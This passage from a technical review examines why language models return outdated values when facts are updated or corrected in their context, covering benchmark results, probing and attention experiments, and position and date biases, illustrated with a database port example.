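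The studies disagree about which old value a model tends to give. In the streams with three values per key, Chattaraj and Raj found that wrong values came mostly from early positions. Wang and Sun found the opposite at low counts, and so did Guo and colleagues. When Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with four old values, 81.4% of the old-value answers gave the most recent one, against 25% expected by chance. They attribute the difference from Chattaraj and Raj to the protocol. Guo and colleagues asked about one variable rather than 46, which may well matter, but nobody has varied that alone.

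### Does a larger model help?

Wang and Sun found that larger models resist interference better. In a regression on 30 open models, size class was a significant predictor, but context window length was not. Together, the two variables explained 26% of the variation between models. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in how well models recalled first values, but only 6% for latest values, which was not statistically significant.

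They suggest that their sample contains more mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total size overstates their effective capacity. Wang and Sun also found that they did no better than ordinary models of similar total size, and often worse.

A simpler problem with the newer result is that Chattaraj and Raj had to use estimated sizes for most commercial models, because companies don't publish them. They list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 2,500 billion parameters each, although their scores for latest values were 99.2, 109.1 and 21.0. Size errors like this would hide a real relationship. Wang and Sun's finding is more reliable because they restricted their regression to open models.

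But size explains only part of the difference in scores. Among the Llama 3 models in Chattaraj and Raj's table, whose sizes are public, the score rises from 1.0 at 1 billion parameters to 57.1 at 8 billion and 87.1 at 70 billion, then falls to 57.2 at 405 billion. All seven Claude models, including the small Haiku versions, score above 124. This suggests that training also matters, though the table can't show what Anthropic did differently.

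### Where recent models succeed and fail

Guo and colleagues tested more recent models on new dialogues in which one variable had 256 old values. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly. GPT-4o got only three or four right, depending on the output setting, although it answered correctly on every matching dialogue without overwrites. For at least some models, hundreds of plain overwrites no longer cause errors when the question is about one variable.

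Recent models also do well when they have to act on updated information. In 24 invented booking and scheduling tasks with changing requirements, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best action on 88 to 95 of the 96 prompts that included the full history. Every action the scoring program could read was the best one, and the remaining answers were missing, cut off or unusable.

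A much harder task in the same study uses a log from a warehouse or a software build system. The log starts with 16 slots, each holding one item, and each operation moves the contents of two, three or four slots around in a cycle. Only committed operations in the real system count, so the model must skip aborted operations and those in a test environment. After 2,048 operations, the model must say which item is in a particular slot.

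| Model | Correct from the full log | Correct from a list of the final contents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Nine of Claude's failures hit the limit of 128,000 output tokens. In the other 13, it named an item that had been in the slot earlier. Guo and colleagues present this as the same kind of error as returning an old preference, but that classification is less informative here. The 16 items move among the 16 slots for so long that most have probably been in any given slot at some point, so almost any wrong answer would count as an old value.

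One of Claude's errors looks more like a slip in a long calculation. Claude correctly traced the slot's contents backwards through 210 moves, then picked the wrong slot at operation 514. Unlike FactConsolidation, the log never states the current value, so the model has to work it out. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all four trial logs when given the full log, but succeeded on all four when the log had no irrelevant operations or included an accurate list of the slots' contents shortly before the end. Four cases are few, but they suggest that agents should save the current state now and then as well as the changes.

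### What reasoning fixes

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but the earlier studies found little benefit from this. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, and only one did better. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests, reasoning models were the best group at recalling first values and the worst at recalling latest ones.

The result for o1 is so extreme that interference may not fully explain it. With linear interpolation between the tested levels, a model would score 22.0 if its accuracy were perfect at three values per key and zero from ten onwards. Yet o1 recalled first values perfectly even at 300 values per key. Such a sudden collapse could have another cause, such as how the model handled the output, but the summary scores are not enough to tell.

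Guo and colleagues found more encouraging results. One sentence of reasoning improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy when the context held two to eight old values, but allowing a longer answer did not. With 256 old values, GPT-4o still gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts after the same short reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini, which reasoned for longer, made no errors.

GPT-5 did much worse in Chattaraj and Raj's tests, but those were much harder. At 200 values per key, their stream contains 9,200 pairs, and the model must give 46 answers at once. Wang and Sun's fixed-length test shows how much the number of answers matters. Reasoning probably helps most when a model can find the updates to one fact and compare them, and less when it has to do this for dozens of facts at once. It doesn't remove errors from long calculations, since both models that failed on the operation logs used reasoning.

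None of this evidence shows whether reasoning would fix the errors in the swapped-statement test. Poikarayil and colleagues turned reasoning off for Qwen3-14B because it had used up the 64 tokens allowed for the answer.

### One error and one correction

Some stored facts, such as a build number or the status of a ticket, could realistically be updated hundreds of times, and the tests above apply fairly directly to those. The port example has only two values, so results at 300 values per key would greatly overstate the risk there. The relevant evidence is each study's results with the fewest values per key.

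With only a few old values in the context, results depend heavily on the model. The 39 models Chattaraj and Raj tested averaged about 94% accuracy with two old values for each of 46 keys. In Guo and colleagues' dialogues with one old preference, Qwen2.5-7B gave the current one in 88 of 120 cases, but it did far worse when the old preference came up again near the question. GPT-4o answered all 720 prompts correctly in a broader set of dialogues with one or four old values. In the swapped-statement test, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 44.6% of the time with a single old value, but the old value in that test usually matched what the model had learned in training.

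The port example shares that feature, which is a reason to expect more errors than the word-list tests suggest. A small model might well answer 5432 even with entry 47 in the context. A current reasoning model would probably answer 5610 if the context made the order clear, but that is an extrapolation, because none of these studies tested such a model on a single old value that its training also supports.

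These experiments also make the choice easier than it often is with a real store, because their prompts either say which value is newer or list the updates in order and ask for the latest. Entries retrieved from a real store may instead be sorted by search score and have no dates. If entry 47 had also lost the word "Correction", the model could not tell which port number came later, and a wrong answer would not be evidence of interference.

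In most of these tests, the old value was right until something replaced it, whereas entry 12 was never right. A correction may be easier to follow than an update because it explicitly marks the earlier entry as wrong, but these experiments don't compare the two.

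## What happens inside the model when it picks an old value

Suppose a user's preferred learning style was visual, and the user later changed it to reading. If the model answers "visual", it may have lost the newer value, or it may still hold both values and select the wrong one. Someone would have to supply the newer value again if the model had lost it, but otherwise it could in principle be recovered from inside the model.

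Researchers look at the model's internal vectors to tell these cases apart. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. The vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, and the hidden state after the last layer at the final position determines the next token.

### Reading the current value from a hidden state

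A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read one piece of information from a hidden state h. For each candidate value v, it computes a probability:

q(v | h) = softmax(Wh + b)ᵥ

Researchers fit W and b on examples with known answers and leave the model itself unchanged. Guo and colleagues did this with 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes a preference about music, meals or learning style one to six times. The probe read the final layer at the position where the answer begins and predicted one of 21 values. They tested it only on dialogues it had not been trained on.

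When the model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value a mean probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. After the researchers shuffled the labels, the figure was 3.2% to 6.4%, close to the 4.8% expected from guessing among 21 values. The hidden state therefore still held information that distinguished the current value from the old ones. After adjustment for prompt length, the probabilities were about 7 percentage points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the signal was only somewhat weaker.

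*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a simpler task. The prompts assign one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler text after each, and then ask for KEY1. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a probe recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The competing word belonged to a different key, so this is only indirect evidence about old values.

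A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe learns from labelled examples how to read the hidden state, while the model produces its answer with different weights. The test dialogues also used the same variables, values and templates as the training dialogues, so the probe might do worse on ordinary conversation.

The answers labeled as errors are not all clearly wrong. In half of the dialogues, the user mentions an old value again near the question, saying they are "still thinking about" it, which a reader could reasonably take as a change of mind. Guo and colleagues found that 507 of Qwen's 589 old-value answers came from this half. When they reworded the remark to say that the value was no longer current, Qwen's rate of old-value answers in these dialogues fell from about 85% to about 26%. They didn't repeat the internal measurements on the reworded dialogues,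 so the probe results largely describe how models handle an ambiguous reminder.

### Attention to old values

If the current value is still available, the next place to look is attention. For each head, Guo and colleagues added up the attention from the answer position to the old values, A_old, and to the current value, A_current. They then calculated the old values' share:

ρ = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

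An attention head that puts 6% of its attention on old values and 4% on the current one has an old-value share of 60%, because the share excludes the 90% that goes elsewhere.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the average share across heads was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly, after adjustment for prompt length. The gap was largest in the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.8, so there was no clear difference. A few heads may still matter in Llama, since an average over all heads could hide their effect.

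A second comparison used pairs of dialogues with the same number of tokens, only one of which contained a conflicting update. The update shifted attention towards the old value in all five models with reliable controls, including Llama. But the shift also appeared when the model answered correctly, so some attention to old values doesn't in itself cause an error.

Even the large gap in Qwen is only a correlation. The model might attend to an old value because earlier layers have already favoured it. To test for a cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

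### Replacing parts of a failed run

Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value and made a version of each that the model answered correctly. To do this, they renamed the variable in the earlier assignments, so that those lines no longer applied to the question, but kept every value and position the same. They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one.

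They measured the result with g, the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one:

R = 100 · (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed)

An R of 100 means the replacement restored the whole gap, and a negative R means it pushed the model further towards the old value.

| Component copied from the successful run | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
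| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Query at the final position | 11.2% |

The high figure for late hidden states isn't surprising, because those states are only a few steps from the output. The result for the old keys is more informative. In the successful run, the old lines had keys for a different variable, and copying in those keys made the old lines match the question less well and closed about half the gap. So in Qwen, the error occurs partly because the old assignments still match the question.

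The researchers looked for the individual heads responsible in Pythia-160M, an open model with only 144 heads. They identified heads that promoted old values on one set of examples, then removed those heads and tested the model on another set. This corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors, while removing random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average. The 95% range for the random sets reached 29.9%, so the contrast is less sharp than their average suggests.

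One of Pythia's attention heads put 57% of its attention on the current value when the model answered correctly, but only 8% when the model answered with an old value. The information the head would pass on if it attended to the current value hardly changed. Replacing selected inputs to the head's keys recovered 75% of the gap in answer scores, while replacing random inputs recovered only 6%. Both results indicate that the error comes from how the head matches the question to earlier text.

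In Pythia, an early repair also may not last. Correcting the update's key fixed 93% of failures when the question came right after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between. Over the same stretch, the probe's probability for the current value fell from 0.81 to 0.35. In this small model, the current value therefore becomes harder to read as well as to select.

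Chattaraj and Raj proposed removing attention heads from open models to test whether the advantage of early values comes from the architecture or from training. The Pythia experiment doesn't answer this question because it doesn't compare stages of training or require the model to recall the first value.

### Redirecting attention to the current value

Guo and colleagues also changed attention directly while the model was answering. In selected heads, they added a bias β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted it from those of the old values. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by exp(2β). A program adjusted β to each prompt for five models, and β was fixed for the other two.

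| Model | Bias | Correct, unchanged | Correct, attention redirected | Correct, current value restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adjusted | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adjusted | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adjusted | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Adjusted | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adjusted | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% |
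| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

Redirecting attention to random positions had almost no effect, and reversing the direction lowered accuracy. These results are strong evidence that attention can control the answer in most of these models, but weaker evidence that misplaced attention caused the original error, since a large enough change in attention could correct an error that had another cause. This caveat applies most to Llama-3.1-8B, where redirection worked well although average attention hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

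Qwen2.5-14B is the clear exception, since redirection corrected only 13 of its 491 old-value errors. It is the largest model in the table, but the researchers also chose its heads by a different method and used a weaker bias than for Qwen2.5-7B, so it is unclear from this result whether redirection stops working in larger models.

Redirection has limited practical use because a program must first find the current value in the dialogue, and that program could then answer the question itself. Restating the current value in the prompt is easier and worked better in all four Qwen and Mistral models with up to 14 billion parameters. It was less reliable in Llama-3.1-8B, which still answered about a third of the questions wrongly when the current value was restated just before the question.

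Only Qwen2.5-7B has positive results from all four methods: the probe, the comparison of right and wrong answers, component replacement and attention redirection. Llama-3.1-8B has positive results from the probe and attention redirection, and Pythia-160M has them from a probe and from replacing or removing components. The evidence for Mistral and Gemma is that redirecting their attention changes the answer.

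### How old values can win together

A current value can have the highest attention score and still receive less attention than the old values combined. Suppose its score is higher by d than the score of each of k old values. If a head attends only to these values, the softmax gives the current one a share of:

exp(s + d) / [exp(s + d) + k · exp(s)] = 1 / (1 + k · exp(−d))

Here s is the score of each old value. The following shares use d = 2 and are illustrative, not measured from a model.

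| Old values, k | Share of the current value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 8 | 48% |
| 64 | 10% |

The current value's score is the same in every row, so its share of attention falls only because the number of old values grows. To keep its 88% share against 64 old values, its advantage d would have to rise from 2 to about 6.2. In the port example, entry 12 and its two copies count as three old values, which would leave entry 47 with 71% of the attention at d = 2.

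The share falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of k through the middle of its range. Wang and Sun measured a similar decline in accuracy, although other mechanisms could produce a curve like this.

Guo and colleagues built a one-layer model of this competition, which assumes that the probability of giving a value equals the attention on it. If all attention scores stay fixed, adding unrelated text reduces the attention on current and old values by the same proportion, so the odds between them don't change. But in their experiments, longer stretches of unrelated text lowered accuracy when old values were present. The scores must therefore change in longer prompts, possibly because of distance.

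The one-layer model adds distance through rotary position encoding, a common way of telling a model where each token stands. The method splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. For an entry r tokens before the question, the attention score becomes a sum of waves:

s(r) = Σ_b w_b · cos(r · θ_b + ψ_b)

Each pair b has its own rotation speed θ_b, and the content of the query and key determines its strength w_b and starting angle ψ_b. Because a cosine rises and falls with distance, a nearer entry doesn't always get a higher score.

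Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every 10 tokens. The current value is one token before the question and the old value is five tokens before it. Their scores are 0.81 and −1, so the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. If both values move five tokens further away, in the same order, the scores become −0.81 and 1, and the odds become about 6 to 1 in favour of the old value.

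Real models combine many such waves across many layers, and they can learn to favour the latest value. The example only shows that rotary encoding doesn't guarantee this preference. The attention measurements don't separate the effect of distance from that of content, so nobody knows how many actual errors arise this way.

### Finding the right entry and still misreading it

The one-layer model also assumes that attention determines the answer. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Gong tested 15 open models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on the N-back task. The model reads a stream of letters and outputs whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. A lure is a letter that instead matches one at a neighbouring position.

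When the models missed a true match, their most important heads had usually attended to the right letter. They attended elsewhere in only 16% of misses in the two-back version and 7% in the three-back version. In the other misses, the error had to arise later, when the model turned what it had read into an answer.

Gong then compared two remedies by measuring how well the models' responses separated matches from non-matches. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised this measure by a median of 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of every letter except the right one raised it by 0.60. For comparison, the unmodified models scored a median of 0.91 on the four-back version.

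These results conflict with the success of redirection less than they seem to, because sharpening strengthens whatever a head already favours, whereas redirection moves attention to a position that a program has identified as correct. When Gong's models mistook a lure for a match, a neighbouring line had received more attention than the correct one in over 90% of cases. Attention may therefore contribute to some errors, while interference from other content causes others. But the N-back task has no updates, so it can't show how often each plays a part when a model picks an old value.

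### Does the model register the contradiction?

A hidden state might also carry a signal that two pieces of information disagree, whichever one the model chooses. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, training probes to detect whether a passage contradicted or supported the answer Llama3-8B had learned in training. Accuracy peaked at about 90% around layer 14. The accuracy of a second probe, which predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its trained knowledge, improved until layer 16.

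Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the conflict before it decides which source to use. The timing fits that account, but two probes that peak two layers apart don't show that detecting the conflict leads to the decision. The paper's main results also come from passages with swapped names, so the first probe may partly have detected that the new name fit poorly with the rest of the passage.

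Yang and colleagues studied contradictions within the context, which are closer to the case of two entries. They paired each conflicting set of evidence with a consistent version and trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell them apart. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random conflicting prompt above a random consistent one, where 0.5 is chance. For most types of conflict, AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers, and GPT-OSS-20B showed similar patterns. The probes detected temporal conflicts in early layers and conflicts involving misinformation in later ones.

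The comparison may be flawed because most of the consistent versions leave out the conflicting evidence. The conflicts over time had an average of 2.26 pieces of evidence, so their consistent versions must often have had just one. A probe could tell the consistent prompts from the conflicting ones by their length or number of passages, without detecting a contradiction.

Length probably isn't the whole explanation. The probe stayed near chance on news articles that disagreed only in emphasis and framing, even though the consistent versions of those articles also left out evidence. This suggests that the signal may also be weak when no single statement openly contradicts another. Direct contradictions, such as "The port is 5432" and "The port is 5610", are an easier case.

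A model can also resolve a conflict incorrectly even when a probe can detect it. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered only 19.5% of the questions about conflicts over time, although the probe separated those conflicts well. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a preference for earlier evidence.

### What remains unknown for large closed models

All of these internal measurements come from open models, the largest of which has 20 billion parameters. Probing a model requires access to its hidden states, and replacing a key or redirecting attention requires access to its computation. The companies that run closed models have this access, but outside researchers usually see only the output. Guo and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 only on their answers, and Yang and colleagues did the same with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

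Those answers aren't enough to identify the mechanism, because an old value can also come from an error in a long calculation, as may have happened with the warehouse logs. Reasoning models are harder to diagnose because a wrong value may appear early in their intermediate text and then be copied into the final answer. In that case, a probe at the answer position would miss the original error.

The main experiments on old values also don't test the effect of trained knowledge, because training doesn't make "visual" the default learning style. If an open model wrongly answered 5432, redirecting its attention from entry 12 to entry 47 could help show whether the number came from entry 12 or from the model's weights. None of these studies tried this on a fact with a trained default.

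## Position in the prompt and date of the entry

Researchers use "recency" for at least four different things. An entry can be recent because it appears late in the context, near the question, or because an agent wrote it recently. The fact it contains may have become true recently, whatever the date on the entry. Or the entry may be the last in a chain of updates and so replace the others. In Wang and Sun's word streams, the latest value both appears later in the text and replaces the earlier ones, so those tests can't show whether a model relies on the value's position or on its being the latest update.

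In a real store, the four can point to different entries. Suppose that one of the two summaries in the port example came after the correction and that an agent has also noted a planned change. Leaving the other summary aside, the store holds these entries:

| Entry | Written | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 March | The staging database listens on port 5432. |
| 47 | 2 April | Correction: the port is 5610. |
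| 52 | 4 April | The staging database moves to port 5700 on 1 May. |
| 58 | 9 April | Summary: the staging database listens on port 5432. |

On 10 April, an agent asks which port the staging database listens on. Following the order of updates gives 5610, which is correct, because entry 47 corrects entry 12 and entry 58 only repeats the error. Choosing the entry written last gives 5432, from entry 58. Choosing the entry with the latest effective date gives 5700, from entry 52, which won't be true for another three weeks. Excluding values that haven't taken effect removes entry 52 but doesn't decide between entries 12 and 47, because a correction covers the same period as the error it corrects.

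An entry's position in the prompt depends on the software. A retriever that sorts by similarity will probably rank entry 47 last, since the other three share more words with the question. If the software pastes the best match first, entry 47 ends up next to the question. If it pastes the best match last, nearest the question, entry 47 ends up furthest away. Given the same four entries, a model that favours late text could then get the port right with one program and wrong with another.

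Papers use "recency bias" both for a preference for text that appears late in the prompt and for a preference for entries with newer dates. Calling the first "position bias" and the second "date bias" distinguishes them.

### Swapping two entries

The simplest way to measure position bias is to show a model two contradictory entries, A and B, and then ask the same question again with the entries swapped. Suppose the model always gives one of the two answers:

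| Order | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, B last | 70% | 30% |
| B first, A last | 40% | 60% |

A is chosen 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, so coming first adds 30 percentage points. Averaged over both orders, A is chosen 55% of the time, which puts it 10 points ahead of B. Testing only with A first would show a lead of 40 points.

When the two entries swap positions, everything else has to stay the same, including any dates. Measuring date bias requires a second swap, in which the entries exchange dates, so each pair produces four prompts. If the model chooses A 55% of the time when A has the newer date and 35% when it has the older one, averaged over both orders, the date effect is 20 points. Answers that give both values or neither need a separate count. Calculating the position effect for each pair also helps, because a preference for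 the first entry on some questions can cancel a preference for the last entry on others.

### Evidence for early positions

Yang and colleagues report that models favor early text in ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 cases with conflicting evidence in the prompt. In 2,751 cases, the task is to find the correct answer. In the other 3,030, the model should write a balanced summary of several legitimate accounts. In one case, the question is what Peter Cusack is known for, and the evidence describes both a musician and a rugby league player of that name.

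The position results come from the summaries. Yang and colleagues measured how much each piece of evidence contributed using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what a member adds to every possible group. Let v(S) be the average log-probability that a small separate model assigns to the words of the summary when it reads only the pieces in S. With two pieces, the contribution of the first is:

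φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

Piece 1's contribution is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds when piece 2 is already there. Yang and colleagues set negative contributions to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%.

When Llama-3.1-8B summarized text about people or things that share a name, the first piece in the prompt accounted for 69.0% of the measured contribution to the summary. An equal share would be about a third, since these cases have just under three pieces on average. The first piece also contributed more than an equal share when the model summarized evidence at different levels of detail (38.4%) or opposing opinions (35.0%). Early pieces contributed more than later ones in all seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

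An unequal share could come from content rather than position if the dataset tends to list the more informative piece first. Yang and colleagues therefore shuffled the evidence. The share of "Evidence 1" fell from 69.0% to 59.0% in the shared-name summaries and rose from 35.0% to 47.4% in the opinion summaries. They conclude that position causes the imbalance. This follows if "Evidence 1" means whichever piece comes first after shuffling, but they don't specify this. If the label stayed with the original piece, the figures would instead be evidence that its content causes the imbalance.

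Summarizing also differs from answering the port question. A model may write the most about the first source just because it covers its sources in order, and that is weak evidence of which of two port numbers it would choose.

One experiment does use questions with a single right answer. Yang and colleagues recorded Llama's hidden states for each piece of evidence alone and for all the pieces together. While the model was answering, they added a fixed vector that pushed its hidden states towards the average of the single-piece states. Accuracy on questions about time rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, which they take as causal evidence of a harmful position bias. But a second vector, which only strengthens the model's reliance on the context as a whole, raised accuracy to 34.7%, so most of the gain may have little to do with position. In GPT-OSS-20B, the first vector raised accuracy only from 63.2%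 to 64.1%, while the second raised it to 65.5%.

### Evidence for late positions

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, found the opposite pattern in data that programs return to agents. They combined real records, such as hotel rooms and car rentals, into JSON files (text with labelled fields) of about 80,000 tokens. They moved the record containing the answer through eight positions, and models tended to do better when it came late.

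Accuracy changed with position by 5% for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral-large. Mistral-large already did poorly on files of this size, since its accuracy had dropped by 91% as they grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Only one record in each file answers the question, so the test measures how well a model finds a fact, not how it chooses between contradictory facts.

Guo and colleagues tested a case closer to that of an old value and its replacement. They used 600 dialogues in which a user changes a preference and later mentions the old value again, explicitly calling it an earlier choice that is no longer current. This reminder came 20 to 32 messages before the question in one version and 2 to 8 messages before it in the other. Between versions, the reminder swapped places with a neutral exchange, so the messages were exactly the same and the current value stayed where it was. Guo and colleagues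 asked for the latest explicit update and specified in the question that later mentions of earlier choices weren't updates.

| Model | Old value, reminder far | Old value, reminder near | Correct, reminder far | Correct, reminder near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 36.7% | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 98.3% | 96.5% |

Moving the reminder closer raised Qwen's rate of stale answers by 21.8 points (95% interval 18.0 to 25.8). The text labels the value as outdated, so the ambiguity of Guo and colleagues' original dialogues can't explain this increase. GPT-4o never gave the old value, and in its few errors it gave the values of other variables.

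The question's wording may have made Qwen's results worse. In a related test with the same kind of reminder near the question, Qwen answered 62.5% correctly with the original wording, but only 39.2% when the question explained that later mentions weren't updates. Guo and colleagues suggest that the phrase "earlier choices" may draw attention to the old values, although the new question also differed in other ways. The matched test used the explanatory wording in both versions, so its comparison is fair, but 36.7% is not a general estimate of how often Qwen gives stale answers.

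The effect was also smaller when Guo and colleagues repeated the test on 180 generated dialogues, which covered six subjects and included updates to single values and to whole records. Moving the outdated mention closer raised Qwen's rate of stale answers from 21.7% to 27.8%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate hardly changed (3.9% to 2.8%), and GPT-4o again gave no stale answers.

For the port example, the matched test suggests that even a harmless note can mislead a small model. An entry reading "Port 5432 was an error and is no longer in use" repeats the wrong number, and placing it just before the question may make the model more likely to answer with that number.

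### Length, task and model

The same model can favor information near the start or the end of its input, depending on how much text it reads. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six open models with context windows, the most text they can read at once, of about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The researchers placed a short relevant passage at the start, middle or end of unrelated text and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of each model's window.

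They subtracted the accuracy for the middle position from the accuracy for each end:

early advantage = accuracy(first) − accuracy(middle)

late advantage = accuracy(last) − accuracy(middle)

In shorter inputs, models did better with the relevant passage near the start or end than in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Once the input filled more than about half the context window, the advantage of an early position shrank sharply, while that of a late position remained. When the input filled the whole window, Llama-3-70B did best with the passage last, worse with it in the middle and worst with it first.

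Each passage came with two questions, one that only required finding a stated fact and one that required reasoning from it. When a model answered the first correctly, the passage's position had much less effect on whether it answered the second correctly. This suggests that position mainly affects whether the model finds the passage, and has less effect on how the model uses it.

Length partly explains the late preference in Kate and colleagues' test. Their longest files fill about 62% of a 128,000-token window, a common size for recent models, and Veseli and colleagues would expect the early advantage to have faded by that point. Length explains Yang and colleagues' result less well. Their prompts contain only a few pieces of evidence, and in prompts that short the last piece should also have an advantage, but most of the measured contribution comes from the first. The summary task is a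 likely reason, since a model can start with the first source and add less and less from the others.

The result of the matched test by Guo and colleagues fits the advantage for late text that Veseli and colleagues found at all lengths, but it also depends on what the late text is about. In another set of dialogues, the user updated a different variable two turns before the question and didn't mention the old value again. Qwen gave the other variable's value only 16.5% of the time. A late entry about the production database's port would therefore probably cause fewer wrong answers than a late repetition of the staging database's old port.

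Results vary at least as much between models as between these tasks. Position hardly affected GPT-4o in either Kate and colleagues' files or Guo and colleagues' dialogues, while Mistral-large and Qwen2.5-7B were much more sensitive to it. These studies don't show which order is best for a particular model, but a developer could get a usable answer by testing a few hundred pairs from their own store in both orders.

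The prompt's length also changes as an agent works. Five retrieved entries of 40 tokens each take up 200 tokens, less than 0.2% of a 128,000-token window. Veseli and colleagues tested only much longer inputs, so their results don't show how much the order of these entries would matter. But after hours of work, the same context might hold 100,000 tokens, or 78% of the window. In a prompt this full, models find facts least reliably at the start and most reliably near the end. This would favor the error if the agent retrieved entry 47, the correction, at the start and another agent's message repeated the incorrect 5432 near the end.

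None of these four studies simply swapped the order of two short notes that give different values for the same fact. We therefore don't know how large the position effect would be for entries 12 and 47 alone.

### Invented dates

Many systems use a language model as a reranker, which reorders retrieved passages before another model reads the top few. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dates influence this step. For each of 129 search queries, a model ranked 100 passages. The researchers then gave each passage an invented publication date, one year apart, from 1 January 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 1 January 2025 for the last, and had the model rank them again.

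Some passages moved by as many as 95 places. The average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries. Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were among the least sensitive.

Each place in the original ranking corresponds to one year, so a shift of 4.8 years means that the passages now in the top ten had an average original rank of 10.3, compared with 5.5 for the original top ten. Sorting purely by date would have produced a shift of 90 years. The dates therefore moved some passages a long way, but relevance still largely determined the order.

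Even this modest shift may not be date bias. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that replaced one of them had to be newer. If adding dates only made the ranking less stable, the top ten would also have become newer. Random movement would also produce the pattern that Fang and colleagues point out, in which the top of the list became newer and the bottom older, with a turning point near the middle. A control with random dates, or with the newest dates at the top, would distinguish date bias from random movement.

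They also tested four open models on pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. After a model chose one passage, they dated it 1980 and the other 2025, keeping the order the same. The models reversed their choice in up to 25% of cases on average. Because the old date again always went to the chosen passage, some reversals may be close decisions that any added text would have changed. The results make date bias plausible, but the percentages are better treated as upper limits on its size.

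The passages in these tests didn't contradict each other, so the tests show more about which entries reach a model than about which one it relies on when they conflict. In the port example, a reranker with date bias would favour entry 58, which is the newest but wrong. If that pushed entry 47 out of the top five, the answering model would never receive the correction.

### When a newer date is good evidence

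A preference for newer dates isn't always a mistake. When two entries disagree, there are three main explanations: the fact changed between them, the earlier entry was wrong, or the later entry is wrong. Call their probabilities c, e₁ and e₂. If all three are small, the odds that the later entry is right are roughly:

(c + e₁) : e₂

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a port changed between two entries and a 5% chance of error in each. The odds are then 15 to 5, or 3 to 1, in favour of the later entry. If the fact can't change, such as a person's place of birth, the odds are even, and the date gives no reason to prefer either entry. If the later entry is a summary compiled from old notes, its chance of error might be 20%, and the odds for the port fall to 15 to 20. These numbers are invented, but they show that a preference for newer entries should depend on how often the fact changes and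 how the later entry was produced. The preference is a bias when the model applies it regardless of these factors.

For weather reports and developing news, preferring newer text is usually right. In *Re3*, Cao, Ouyang and colleagues designed a retriever for such cases that considers both relevance and time, because outdated documents otherwise interfere. *HoH* (2025) provides a benchmark for the same problem, with questions about facts whose old and current versions both remain in the sources.

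Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, in *When Facts Change*, ask whether models can use a fact's mutability (how likely it is to change) when a retrieved passage contradicts outdated trained knowledge. Mutability corresponds to c in the formula. A model that used it well would give a newer date considerable weight for a port number and almost none for a place of birth.

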